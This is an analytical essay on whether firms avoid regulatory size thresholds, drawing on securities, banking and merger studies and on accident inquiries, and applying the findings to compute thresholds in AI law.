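Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, examined whether companies stayed small to keep the exemption. They compared exempt companies with covered ones worth up to $150 million, using 2,547 companies from January 1999 to September 2001 and 1,291 from June 2003 to December 2005. The covered companies were a useful comparison group because they had little to gain by shrinking. For most of the later period, a company that crossed the line stayed covered until both its revenue and its public float had been below $25 million for two years.

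Once the exemption existed, exempt companies were 8.5 percentage points more likely than expected from the comparison to be below $75 million a year later. Those with a public float of at least $45 million, which were closest to losing the exemption, cut their investment by 3.3% of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies. They also reduced the number of shares outsiders held by about 4%.

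Some of the changes were only in timing. A company's status depended on its public float on one day a year, the last business day of its second financial quarter. In a sample of 175 company-quarters, Gao and colleagues found that the share of bad news in exempt companies' press releases that quarter was 29 percentage points higher than the comparison predicted. Bad news could push down the share price before the float was measured. These companies were also somewhat less likely to report a rise in earnings that quarter, and their earnings tended to rebound in the next one.

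Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, measured the bunching directly using company filings for 1993–2015 and found none before the Act. For 2003 to 2015, the curve predicted 1,121 observations (each one company in one year) between $66 million and $75 million without bunching. The actual number was 151 higher, or about 13%. The curve implies about 125 observations in each $1 million band, so the extra 151 would have filled roughly the first $1.2 million above the $75 million line. The companies that bunched therefore reduced their public float by at most about 1.6%.

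Nearly all of this bunching happened by 2009, and it almost disappeared when the exemption became permanent. Weak bunching can mean that a rule is cheap to follow or that staying below the line is expensive. Dharmapala leans towards the first explanation, because other research suggests that companies can manage their public float without prohibitive cost. Gao and colleagues note that early compliance was unusually expensive because official guidance came late and few auditors knew how to do the work. If AI laws follow the same course, developers will have the most reason to avoid them in the first few years, before assessments become routine.

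Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the line to measure how compliance affected the companies that could not avoid it. He collected the public float of 301 companies and compared those on either side of $75 million in 2004. Because some companies had manipulated their 2004 figures, he used their 2002 figures to predict which side they would otherwise have been on. Section 404 led companies to report their earnings more conservatively, but it also imposed real costs and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. In an earlier draft, which Gao and colleagues cite, Iliev found that audit fees doubled for small companies in their first year of compliance.

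A manager might shrink a company to save shareholders these costs, or because an effective assessment would expose how he benefits from running it. Gao and colleagues could not distinguish between these motives. The difference matters for safety because an AI developer that avoids a costly formality is much less worrying than one that avoids scrutiny of a known danger.

### Banks just below $10 billion and $50 billion

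The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 regulated banks more strictly as their assets passed certain amounts. According to *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, the rules for banks above $50 billion included capital and liquidity requirements, stress tests, and a yearly "living will" (a plan for closing the bank if it fails).

Alvero, Ando and Xiao, in *Watch What They Do*, found that banks bunched below $10 billion and $50 billion after the Act. Banks had not bunched there before the Act, and they did not bunch below $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new rules applied. A general preference for round numbers is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

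Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, studied how banks stayed below the thresholds. Stock-market reactions implied that investors expected banks above the thresholds to face higher net regulatory costs. Banks just below a threshold grew their assets and total lending more slowly than other banks and charged higher interest on loans. They seem to have taken only business profitable enough to justify moving closer to the threshold. Their risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts riskier lending more heavily, also grew more slowly. The study therefore provides good evidence that banks avoided regulation, but no sign that they used their exemption to take on more risk.

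Avoidance also depends on how many duties start at a line. In 2019, regulators replaced the single category of banks above $50 billion with four, adding a smaller set of requirements at each step. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework*, studied 2016 to 2023 and found that the change reduced bunching below the thresholds. California's AI law is closer to the old arrangement, because a developer already above 10^26 operations takes on nearly all the serious duties at once when its revenue passes $500 million.

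### Mergers below the reporting line

Since 1976, companies planning a large merger in the United States have had to notify the federal antitrust agencies and wait before completing it. In February 2001, Congress raised the notification threshold from about $15 million to $50 million. A merger of any size is still unlawful if it may substantially lessen competition, and the agencies can challenge unreported mergers. The equivalent in AI law would be to exempt some developers from filing but keep their residual duty.

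In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), Wollmann studied about 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. His figures come from the *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018).

| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications of mergers in the newly exempt range | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations of mergers in that range | 160 | 12 |
| Investigations of larger mergers | 286 | 250 |

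Once firms no longer had to notify the agencies of smaller mergers, the share of these mergers that the agencies investigated fell from about one in thirteen to fewer than one in a hundred. The agencies could still have learned about the deals from the news or from complaints, but in practice they could hardly enforce the legal standard without the notifications.

Companies also changed which mergers they attempted. Wollmann compared mergers between competitors, which antitrust officials might block, with mergers between companies in different industries, which officials were unlikely to block. After 2001, competitor mergers in the newly exempt range rose sharply relative to cross-industry mergers, with no such change among larger deals. He estimates that the amendment led to about 324 additional competitor mergers a year. The increase was about 21% when he excluded deals worth more than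 $150 million to make the comparison group more similar.

These mergers may have been harmless. Stapp (2019) objects in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that the industry categories are far broader than the markets in which companies compete, so many of the "competitors" may not have been rivals. Companies might also have gone ahead with harmless deals that they had previously dropped because of the cost of a review or the risk of a mistaken challenge. Wollmann acknowledges that his results don't show whether the higher line did more harm than good.

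Later studies of single industries examined the effects of mergers exempt from reporting. Wollmann, in *How to Get Away with Merger*, found that exempt mergers between dialysis providers almost completely avoided enforcement, increased concentration and led to worse care, as measured by patients' hospitalisation and death rates. Feng, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Mergers that Matter*, studied acquisitions of patented brand-name drugs from 2007 to 2019. Net prices rose by an average of 60% after deals below the reporting line, and by a small and statistically insignificant amount after deals above it. Both studies' results suggest that companies were completing harmful mergers that a review would have stopped or discouraged, although small deals may differ from large ones in other ways.

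Wollmann did not look for bunching at $50 million, partly because the law forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to avoid notification. Bunching would also have been hard to detect because buyers and sellers like round prices. There were 293 deals worth exactly $50 million, compared with fewer than ten in the $100,000 band just below. From 2005, however, the line rose with national income each year, so it was usually a less round number. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), Kepler, Naiker and Stewart report an unusually large number of deals just below the line from 2001 to 2019.

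The excess moved with the line every year. It did not appear among hotel and property deals, which are always exempt. Deals just below the line more often included an earnout, a later payment that depends on how the business performs. Earnouts give the buyer more discretion over the stated price. Deals just below the line were also more likely to involve direct competitors, and in retailing, prices rose after these deals.

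A company can also change a deal's form. According to HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026), Nvidia licensed technology from the AI chip maker Groq and agreed to hire its key employees instead of buying the company, and apparently neither side notified the agencies. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested that Nvidia may have broken the rule against avoidance.

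Exempt companies also became less open about their mergers. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that the numbers of mergers with undisclosed and published prices moved together until 2001, but by 2011 the undisclosed group had grown by nearly 50% relative to the other. He argues that some companies keep quiet because an announcement could alert antitrust agencies to a deal they would otherwise miss.

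### Staying exempt and taking less care

These studies give much better evidence that companies avoid size lines than that the lines make them less careful. A company that keeps its public float at $74 million to stay below a line may still have excellent accounts.

| Study | Did companies change size, timing or form to stay exempt? | Did exempt companies take less care or do more harm? |
|---|---|---|
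| Gao and colleagues | Yes | No evidence |
| Dharmapala | Yes, mostly before 2010 | No evidence |
| Iliev | Some did | Indirect evidence, since covered companies reported earnings more conservatively |
| Alvero and colleagues; Bouwman and colleagues | Yes | No evidence |
| Wollmann, on the 2001 change | Not the main question | They attempted more competitor mergers, but the harm is uncertain |
| Kepler and colleagues, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog | Yes | Some evidence, from higher retail prices |
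| Wollmann, on dialysis; Feng and colleagues, on drugs | Not the main question | Yes, through worse care and higher prices |

Even the evidence of harm is not about a company's own risk assessment. A dialysis chain buying its only local rival probably understood what the merger would do to competition. It went ahead because officials were unlikely to notice. An AI developer, by contrast, may not know whether its model is dangerous without testing it.

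Exempt companies may be less careful than companies the law covers, or less careful than they would have been without the law. Iliev's result fits the first meaning, since Section 404 made covered companies more conservative and left exempt ones roughly as they were. That is a reason to extend the duty to more companies. Only evidence of the second would show that a size line displaces voluntary care, and none of these studies measures it. To do so for Section 404, researchers would have to compare the quality of exempt companies' internal controls before and after 2002.

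A developer below 10^26 operations remains subject to negligence law, but the merger results make this less reassuring. Small mergers also remained subject to antitrust law, yet investigations of them fell by more than 90% once companies stopped filing notifications. However, someone injured by an AI model can sue without waiting for a regulator, if they learn that the model was involved.

### Why avoidance would be harder to recognise in AI

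Companies normally want to grow, so when an unusual number of banks stop just short of $10 billion, regulation is the obvious explanation. Compute, by contrast, is a cost that developers already try to reduce, as Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, an outside observer cannot tell whether it was avoiding the law, had found a more efficient training method, or had run out of money.

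A leading company that deliberately stays below the line may have to accept a less capable model than it wants. But a company that learns to get the same capability from less computation escapes the law as a side effect, perhaps without anyone there having discussed the threshold.

The statistical method would also be hard to apply to AI models. Dharmapala could compare 151 extra observations with more than a thousand expected ones. If researchers expected five models a year just below 10^26 operations and found seven, the difference could easily be chance. They couldn't use earlier years as a baseline either, because the amount of computation developers use changes so quickly.

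Developers' response when a legislature changed the threshold would be better evidence. If they had been stopping just below 10^26 operations and began stopping just below a new, higher figure, greater efficiency would not explain the change. Internal records of why a company chose the size of a training run would be better still.

Researchers may have more success with the revenue line, since AI companies want revenue as much as banks want assets. A developer that reported $495 million three years in a row would raise the suspicion that it was staying below California's line on purpose. A company near the line could not avoid it by splitting the business between subsidiaries, but it could ask a large customer to sign in January instead of December, because only revenue from the previous calendar year counts.

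## What accident inquiries found about compliance and safety

Official accident inquiries can get closer to people's reasons, because investigators read internal documents and question the people who wrote them. Counts of banks or mergers near a threshold rarely show why any of them stopped there. Several inquiries have asked whether an organisation met its legal requirements and then stopped thinking about the danger those requirements were meant to address. Their findings mainly concern two of the four ways a threshold could reduce risk assessment: ignoring whatever falls outside it, and doing only what a rule lists.

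### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Because the reading on another instrument made it seem that the cooling system held too much water, they cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. Much of the reactor core then melted.

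To get a licence, a nuclear company had to show that its plant could survive a fixed set of accidents, including the sudden break of a large pipe. Engineers tended to assume that a plant able to survive the worst break could also cope with a small leak. But a large break happens so fast that the machinery has to respond by itself, while a small leak develops slowly and leaves much of the response to the operators. The industry therefore knew a great deal about large breaks, which the rules emphasised, but had prepared its operators badly for the small leak that happened.

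The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, appointed by President Carter and chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the nuclear industry had come to equate meeting the regulations with safety. It thought the regulations were so long and complex that they could make plants less safe, because companies and regulators spent so much effort proving compliance. In its clearest example, the plant's operator training programme met the federal standard and its trainees scored above the national average in the licensing examinations, but the training did not prepare them for this accident.

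This is good evidence that the standard was too low, but weaker evidence that it displaced something better, since nobody knows how the company would have trained its operators without a standard. Other failures had little to do with the form of the rules. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors looked beyond the official list of accidents and found the hazard. He urged his colleagues to send operators clearer instructions, but the company did not act in time, and the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

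The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island wanted the regulator to set strict standards and the industry to set and police higher standards of its own, because "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety". It did not recommend replacing rules with a general duty of care.

### Chemicals missing from the list

Some chemicals are fairly harmless alone but explode when they get too hot or touch the wrong substance. In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began requiring companies to analyse the hazards of processes that used certain listed chemicals. It selected the reactive ones from an existing National Fire Protection Association list that rates instability from 0 to 4, taking chemicals rated 3 or 4.

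The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, explained that this approach missed so much because reactivity often depends on the process, including the temperature, pressure, quantities and other substances present (*Improving Reactive Hazard Management*, 2002). A list of individual substances can't cover a danger that arises only when somebody mixes two of them. But a manager could check the list much more easily than work out what a mixture might do.

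The CSB studied 167 serious reactive accidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people, according to ISHN's *Reactives need tighter regulation, says U.S. chemical safety board* (2002). Oil & Gas Journal's *2-year staff investigation points to gaps in OSHA and industry standards* reported that more than half of the 167 involved chemicals covered by neither OSHA's rule nor a similar one from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

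That proportion shows that the lists missed a large part of the danger, but not that companies relaxed because a chemical was missing from them. OSHA's rule dates from 1992 and the EPA's from 1996, so the count includes years when neither list existed. The proportion also depends on how many processes used only unlisted chemicals. Suppose 800 of 1,000 reactive processes did, and those 800 had 55 of 100 accidents. About one in 15 of the unlisted processes would have had an accident, compared with more than one in five of the listed ones. The listed processes would then have been more dangerous, even though most accidents happened elsewhere. A researcher could test whether the list also made companies careless by checking whether accidents with unlisted chemicals became relatively more common after 1992.

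The CSB did find that some companies had not assessed these hazards for themselves. Scientific publications already contained a lot of information about chemical reactivity, but Oil & Gas Journal reported that some companies were not using it. One of the accidents that prompted the study was an explosion in April 1998 at the Morton International dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, which injured nine people. Morton's own chemists had learned while developing the dye that the mixture could overheat and run out of control. Yet the plant's hazard analyses did not deal with a runaway reaction, and the people running the process did not know how dangerous it could be. A longer list might have forced the company to look again, but the omission from the list was only part of the problem, because Morton had also failed to act at the plant on what its chemists had found.

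Companies handling unlisted chemicals still had legal duties. American employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and since 1990 the Clean Air Act has also required companies handling extremely hazardous substances to identify what could go wrong. Similar residual duties would still apply to an AI developer below 10^26 operations. The chemical companies' duties did not prevent the accidents, although nobody knows how many more there would have been without them. Officials tended to invoke the general duty after an accident, when it was too late to prompt an assessment.

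A regulatory list is quick to apply but can take decades to correct. At a hearing in May 2002, an American Chemistry Council representative said that voluntary guidance and better training were the best way to reduce these accidents, EHS Today reported. The CSB instead asked both agencies to extend their rules. It later repeated the request because the gap remained, according to Primatech's *CSB Recommendations on Reactive Hazards to EPA and OSHA*.

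### Grenfell Tower and the 18-metre line

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. During a recent refurbishment, contractors had covered the concrete building with plastic-foam insulation and thin aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

Under an open standard in English law, a building's outer walls had to resist the spread of fire adequately, considering its height, use and position. Government guidance called Approved Document B described ways to meet this standard, but builders could choose another method. Following the guidance did not guarantee compliance with the law, but builders could use it in court as evidence that they had complied, which made the guidance a partial safe harbour.

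If a building had a floor at 18 metres or higher, the guidance called for insulation and "filler" material in the outer walls to be of limited combustibility, which rules out most plastic foams. For the outer surface, it accepted a rating called Class 0, which was based on small tests of how a material's surface burned. Todd, a fire-safety expert who reported to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, put the tower's top storey at about 63 metres, far above the 18-metre threshold, so the guidance called for the stricter precautions. The builders did not avoid stricter requirements by staying below a threshold, as the banks and merging companies had.

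Problems began when people used the guidance to judge products. An aluminium-faced panel can do well in a surface test even if its core is highly combustible. The panels' certificate encouraged readers to treat them as Class 0. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, marketed its foam as acceptable above 18 metres because a wall containing it had passed a large fire test. That result applied only to the tested wall, which included fire-resistant boards that Celotex did not disclose. People choosing materials could find a reassuring label for each one without asking how the whole wall would burn.

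The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found that many people in the construction industry treated the guidance as a complete statement of what the law required. Judith Hackitt, the engineer whom the government asked to review building regulations after the fire, called in *Building a Safer Future* (2018) for a system in which builders thought for themselves instead of following guidance blindly. She believed that detailed instructions worked badly for complex buildings and let the people doing the work avoid responsibility for it.

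But many builders had not followed the guidance. After the fire, the government tested the cladding on other tall buildings and, as Hackitt noted in her interim report of December 2017, found widespread use of aluminium composite panels that did not meet the guidance's limits on combustibility. Some people in the industry had thought those limits didn't apply to the core of a panel. So the guidance set a clear threshold of 18 metres but was unclear about what it required above that height. Grenfell is therefore poor evidence against clear rules. A plain ban on combustible panels above 18 metres would have been cruder than the open standard but, if enforced, would have kept these panels off the tower.

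The law firm Kingsley Napley's summary of Hackitt's findings lists ignorance of the regulations and guidance first, followed by cost-cutting, confusion about who was responsible and weak oversight. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry described all of these problems. Arconic, which made the panels, concealed how badly they burned in the form used on the tower. The architect, the main contractor and the cladding contractor each relied on someone else to check the wall. A fire consultant wrote in a draft that the refurbishment would not worsen external fire spread, promised to confirm this later and never did. The Inquiry found that the local authority's building control officers, who should have caught the mistake, failed too. With so many failures, it is hard to say how much the form of the guidance contributed.

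The Inquiry also criticised using height alone to decide which buildings count as higher-risk. It considered this essentially arbitrary and thought a building's use mattered more, especially whether vulnerable people were likely to live there. A care home with five floors may be harder to evacuate than an office block with 20. Hackitt herself had recommended a height threshold of ten storeys for the buildings her new system would cover first. She wanted those responsible for buildings above that threshold to make a "safety case", a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a building is safe enough for its use.

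### The Nimrod's safety case

A safety case requires an organisation to find the hazards itself, rather than work from a regulator's checklist, and to explain why its precautions are good enough. Britain's Ministry of Defence already required safety cases for its aircraft when an RAF Nimrod, a patrol plane based on a 1940s airliner, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

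*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the Nimrod aircraft's safety case had missed a fire risk. The safety case took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and believed that a careful one would have identified the risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

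BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, wrote the safety case for a team at the Ministry of Defence, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's finding that many of those involved assumed the plane was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That assumption could reduce the work to collecting documents that supported it. BAE left many hazards marked "Open" or "Unclassified", meaning that it had not finished assessing them, and did not tell its customer how many, according to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. The ministry's team and QinetiQ wrongly believed the work was complete.

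The people responsible for assessing the danger hired others to do it, and those others produced paperwork instead of a real assessment. No threshold or list of approved tests caused this. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that Haddon-Cave said the ministry had "outsourced its thinking". It also describes his complaint that safety cases had become "archaeological" exercises, in which people dug up old design documents instead of analysing the aircraft afresh.

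As with the other accidents, the law was only part of the explanation. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes that changes to the aircraft in 1969, 1979 and 1989 had each contributed to the design flaws. Engineers had grown used to fuel leaks on an ageing fleet. The ministry was also cutting costs and reorganising, which left fewer people with time to question a thick report. These pressures might have undermined a fixed checklist too, but one with an entry for fuel leaking near hot pipes would at least have made somebody record an answer about that hazard.

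The Nimrod case is only a partial test of an open standard, because the duty to produce a safety case had both a definite part and an open part. Anyone could see whether the document existed, but only an expert could tell whether its argument was sound. Under pressure, people satisfied the definite part. Haddon-Cave warned against "paper safety" and against audits that checked only whether people had followed the process. California's requirement to publish a safety framework has the same two parts. Anyone can check that a developer has published one, but judging whether it covers the right hazards takes knowledge of the model.

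Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have people who knew the equipment write them, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that writers would start by looking for danger. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the regulator the government created after the review.

### How much an inquiry can prove

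These inquiries established what employees knew, which studies of mortgages or mergers could not. Morton's chemists knew about the runaway reaction, and BAE's staff knew which hazards they had left unfinished. Someone with only accident figures would have concluded that both companies had failed to assess a risk. But Morton had an assessment that didn't reach the people who needed it, and that problem calls for a different remedy from a requirement to assess more.

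Testimony given after an accident needs more caution than documents written before it. A contractor who tells an inquiry that he relied on official guidance may be telling the truth, but he is also offering an excuse. Investigators, for their part, already know which hazard mattered, so they can easily underestimate how much work it would have taken to identify it beforehand. Before the Nimrod fire, the hot pipe was one entry in the engineers' long list of hazards.

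Inquiries also study organisations where something has already gone wrong. Suppose half of all organisations treat safety rules as a tick-box exercise, and that this doubles their risk of an accident. Two-thirds of accidents would then happen at those organisations. If the attitude made no difference, half of accidents would still happen there, so finding it after an accident is only weak evidence that it contributed. The evidence is much stronger if investigators can show how the attitude left a particular hazard unaddressed, as Haddon-Cave did with the hazards that nobody had finished assessing.

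Experts have disputed the value of safety cases on this point. Wilkinson, in a review for the CSB of a paper by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, objected that she gave too much space to the Nimrod accident and that published data, for example from North Sea oil and gas, did not support her doubts. But the benefits of safety cases aren't well tested either. Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021), in *Safety Cases*, observe that supporters have relied on theory and on plausible, common-sense arguments. Neither one notorious failure nor a good theory can settle whether an open duty produces better assessment than a list.

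Some of the inquiries looked beyond the accident itself. Tests after the Grenfell fire covered other tall buildings that had not burned and showed that the tower's type of cladding was common. The CSB surveyed companies and visited sites to see how they managed reactive chemicals, and in 2023 it was preparing a new survey to update the study (CSB, 2023). Haddon-Cave found similar faults in a significant proportion of the ministry's other safety cases. These wider checks make it more likely that the inquiries had found common practices and not just one careless company. They still cannot show what the same organisations would have done under a different kind of law. To find that out, an investigator would need to compare companies with similar hazards under different rules, including companies whose engineers found the danger in time.

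## How AI developers behave around compute thresholds

Outside researchers usually have to study why AI developers chose a particular size of training run from estimates of the computation used, without access to internal documents. Those estimates show no clear sign that developers have kept models below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to avoid regulation, but they are too rough to rule it out. There is even less evidence on whether developers below these thresholds examine their models less carefully.

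### What it costs to stay below

Developers already try to save on computation, and Hyperdimensional argued in 2024 that a compute threshold gives them one more reason to do so.

Heim and Koessler (2024) reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer that shrinks its model to escape the law gives up some of the capability it wanted to sell, because less computation produces a less capable model when the design and training method stay the same. The smaller model should also pose less risk. A threshold based on a benchmark, a standard test of what models can do, would be easier to game, because a developer might lower its model's score on that test without making the model much less capable.

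How much a developer gives up by staying under the threshold depends on how far above it the developer wanted to go. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks how companies train AI models, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer that cuts its training computation by 10% falls only about three and a half weeks behind. One that wanted 5 × 10^26 operations and stopped at 10^26 would give up a year's growth. Heim and Koessler's reply is therefore convincing for a developer that wants to go well past the threshold, but weak for one that would barely cross it.

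In California, a company that stays below the compute threshold also avoids fairly little legal work. It would accept a noticeably worse model to avoid the safety framework and assessments only if it found them unusually burdensome or feared what an assessment might reveal.

### Getting more from less computation

Heim and Koessler's argument assumes a fixed design and training method, but developers keep improving both. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, cites research that better algorithms contribute as much every nine months as doubling the training budget. If that continued, a model that needs 10^26 operations today, the American threshold, would need only 10^25, the European threshold, in about two and a half years.

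Heim and Koessler regard this as natural progress rather than circumvention. That fairly describes the motive, but an equally dangerous model falls outside the law either way. The law journal article describes some benefit in the delay. The first companies to reach a capability need a lot of computation, so a threshold can make them study its dangers and develop precautions before smaller developers catch up. This helps only if the smaller developers then use what the larger ones learned.

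Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is a more deliberate way to save computation. It usually takes much less computation than reaching the same ability from scratch. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that distilling or reusing existing models could leave a highly capable model below a legal threshold. In California, a company that trains its own large model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer even if it never releases that model. However, the duties that apply to each new frontier model may not cover its distilled model. A company that distills someone else's large model may avoid the frontier duties altogether.

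Developers can also use computation when a model answers a question instead of when they train it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it replies and does better on many tasks when given more time. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime counts training computation and that none attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model uses to answer. It suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons longer or makes repeated attempts, though this hundredfold reduction is best read as an illustration.

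The developer or its customer pays for long reasoning with every answer, but long reasoning also makes a model harder to assess. A tester who gives the model ten minutes to plan a cyberattack may miss what it could do in ten hours, and a customer can choose the longer setting after release. Adding inference to the legal count would not solve this, because the total would depend more on a model's popularity than on its danger. According to the law journal article, a popular model answers so many questions that its total inference can exceed its training computation by several orders of magnitude.

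### Disputes over what to count

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that a compute threshold leaves open. If a developer restarts a failed training run from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? Does the count include a training experiment that produced no improvement, or the computation used to generate artificial training data? If a covered model designs a more efficient successor, should the law cover that model too? A developer near the threshold has an interest in the answers, which may differ between states.

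Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the large initial run in which a model learns from a broad collection of data. They note that post-training, the refinement that follows, usually used about 1% as much computation, so including it would change little. That was reasonable in 2024, but Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 industry observers were putting post-training at 10–20% of the total. If a model uses 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and post-training makes up 1% of the total, the model stays below 10^26 with or without post-training. If post-training makes up 15%, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26. The model then exceeds 10^26 on California's count, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not on Heim and Koessler's.

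Regulators who suspect developers of gaming a compute threshold could audit their training records. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would burden companies and use up scarce government expertise without making anyone much safer. Regulators would learn little about the risk of biological weapons by arguing over whether a restarted training run counts twice toward the threshold.

### Looking for avoidance in the estimates

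Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it estimates used at least 10^25 operations, the latest from mid-2025. It gives a figure for 25 of them.

| Estimated training operations | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 1.0–1.2 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 1.6–2.5 × 10^25 | 7 |
| 3.0–3.8 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 5.0–6.4 × 10^25 | 4 |
| More than 10^26 | 2 |

The two models above 10^26 are xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A developer trying to stay just below the American threshold would presumably aim for about 9 × 10^25, but no estimate falls between 6.4 × 10^25 and the threshold. Several developers also slightly exceeded the European threshold of 10^25, when a small cut in compute would have kept them below it. But the list excludes models below 10^25, so it cannot show whether unusually many fall just below that threshold.

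The figures are also too uncertain to show small adjustments. Many developers don't disclose how much computation they used, so Epoch AI often infers it from how well a model performs on benchmarks. When it tried this method on models whose computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations could easily be listed as 4 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26.

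The uncertainty affects OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The list's estimate, based on the model's benchmark scores, is 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips averaged 40% of their maximum speed, a common assumption, training took roughly 1 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 operations, which is at or above the threshold.

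Inferring computation from performance also assumes that a developer's training methods are about as efficient as those used for the comparison models. If a company used an unusually efficient method to stay below a threshold, its model would score like a larger one and the estimate would wrongly place it above the threshold, so the developers most successful at avoiding the law would be the hardest to find.

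### Why GPT-5 probably used less computation than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Each earlier numbered GPT model had used far more training compute than the one before it, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Legislators in California and New York were debating thresholds of 10^26 operations that year. A researcher who knew only how much compute the two models used might well suspect that OpenAI had used less for GPT-5 to stay below those thresholds.

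Epoch AI attributes the change to economics. From about September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made additional post-training far more valuable, so a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could therefore outperform GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with a smaller, cheaper training run.

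That doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 to get an even better one. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked time. Post-training at that scale would have required many more experiments and a lot of specially prepared data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at writing software, and the public had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

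Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also cites a shortage of chips. If OpenAI had continued the old pattern, training GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 operations. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 advanced chips at the start of 2025, and that such a run might have occupied half of them for three months. The company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments.

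Regulation appears in neither explanation. It would have been a weak motive, since President Trump revoked the federal reporting order in January 2025 and California enacted its law only the month after GPT-5 came out. OpenAI might have been anticipating the state laws, but neither account suggests this. Both accounts rely on outside estimates and interviews, though, so they can show that commercial reasons were sufficient but not what OpenAI's managers discussed.

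The same commercial pressures affected other companies. In the two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its computation, according to Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so most leading models would have stayed below about 6 × 10^25. They were well under the American threshold simply because developers had found cheaper ways to improve them. They were also well over the European threshold, which imposes more extensive duties.

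### No estimates for the models that matter most

Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more computation than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. That prediction could have helped to separate the two explanations, since a company avoiding 10^26 would have kept its next model small as well. But no compute estimate has come to light for GPT-6 or for any other closed frontier model of 2026. (A closed model is one whose developer doesn't release the files needed to run it.)

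In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. In early December 2026, the ten newest items in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* covered subjects such as chip shipments, data centres and companies' spending on computation, and none had a title about a particular model's training compute. One report tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which led Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

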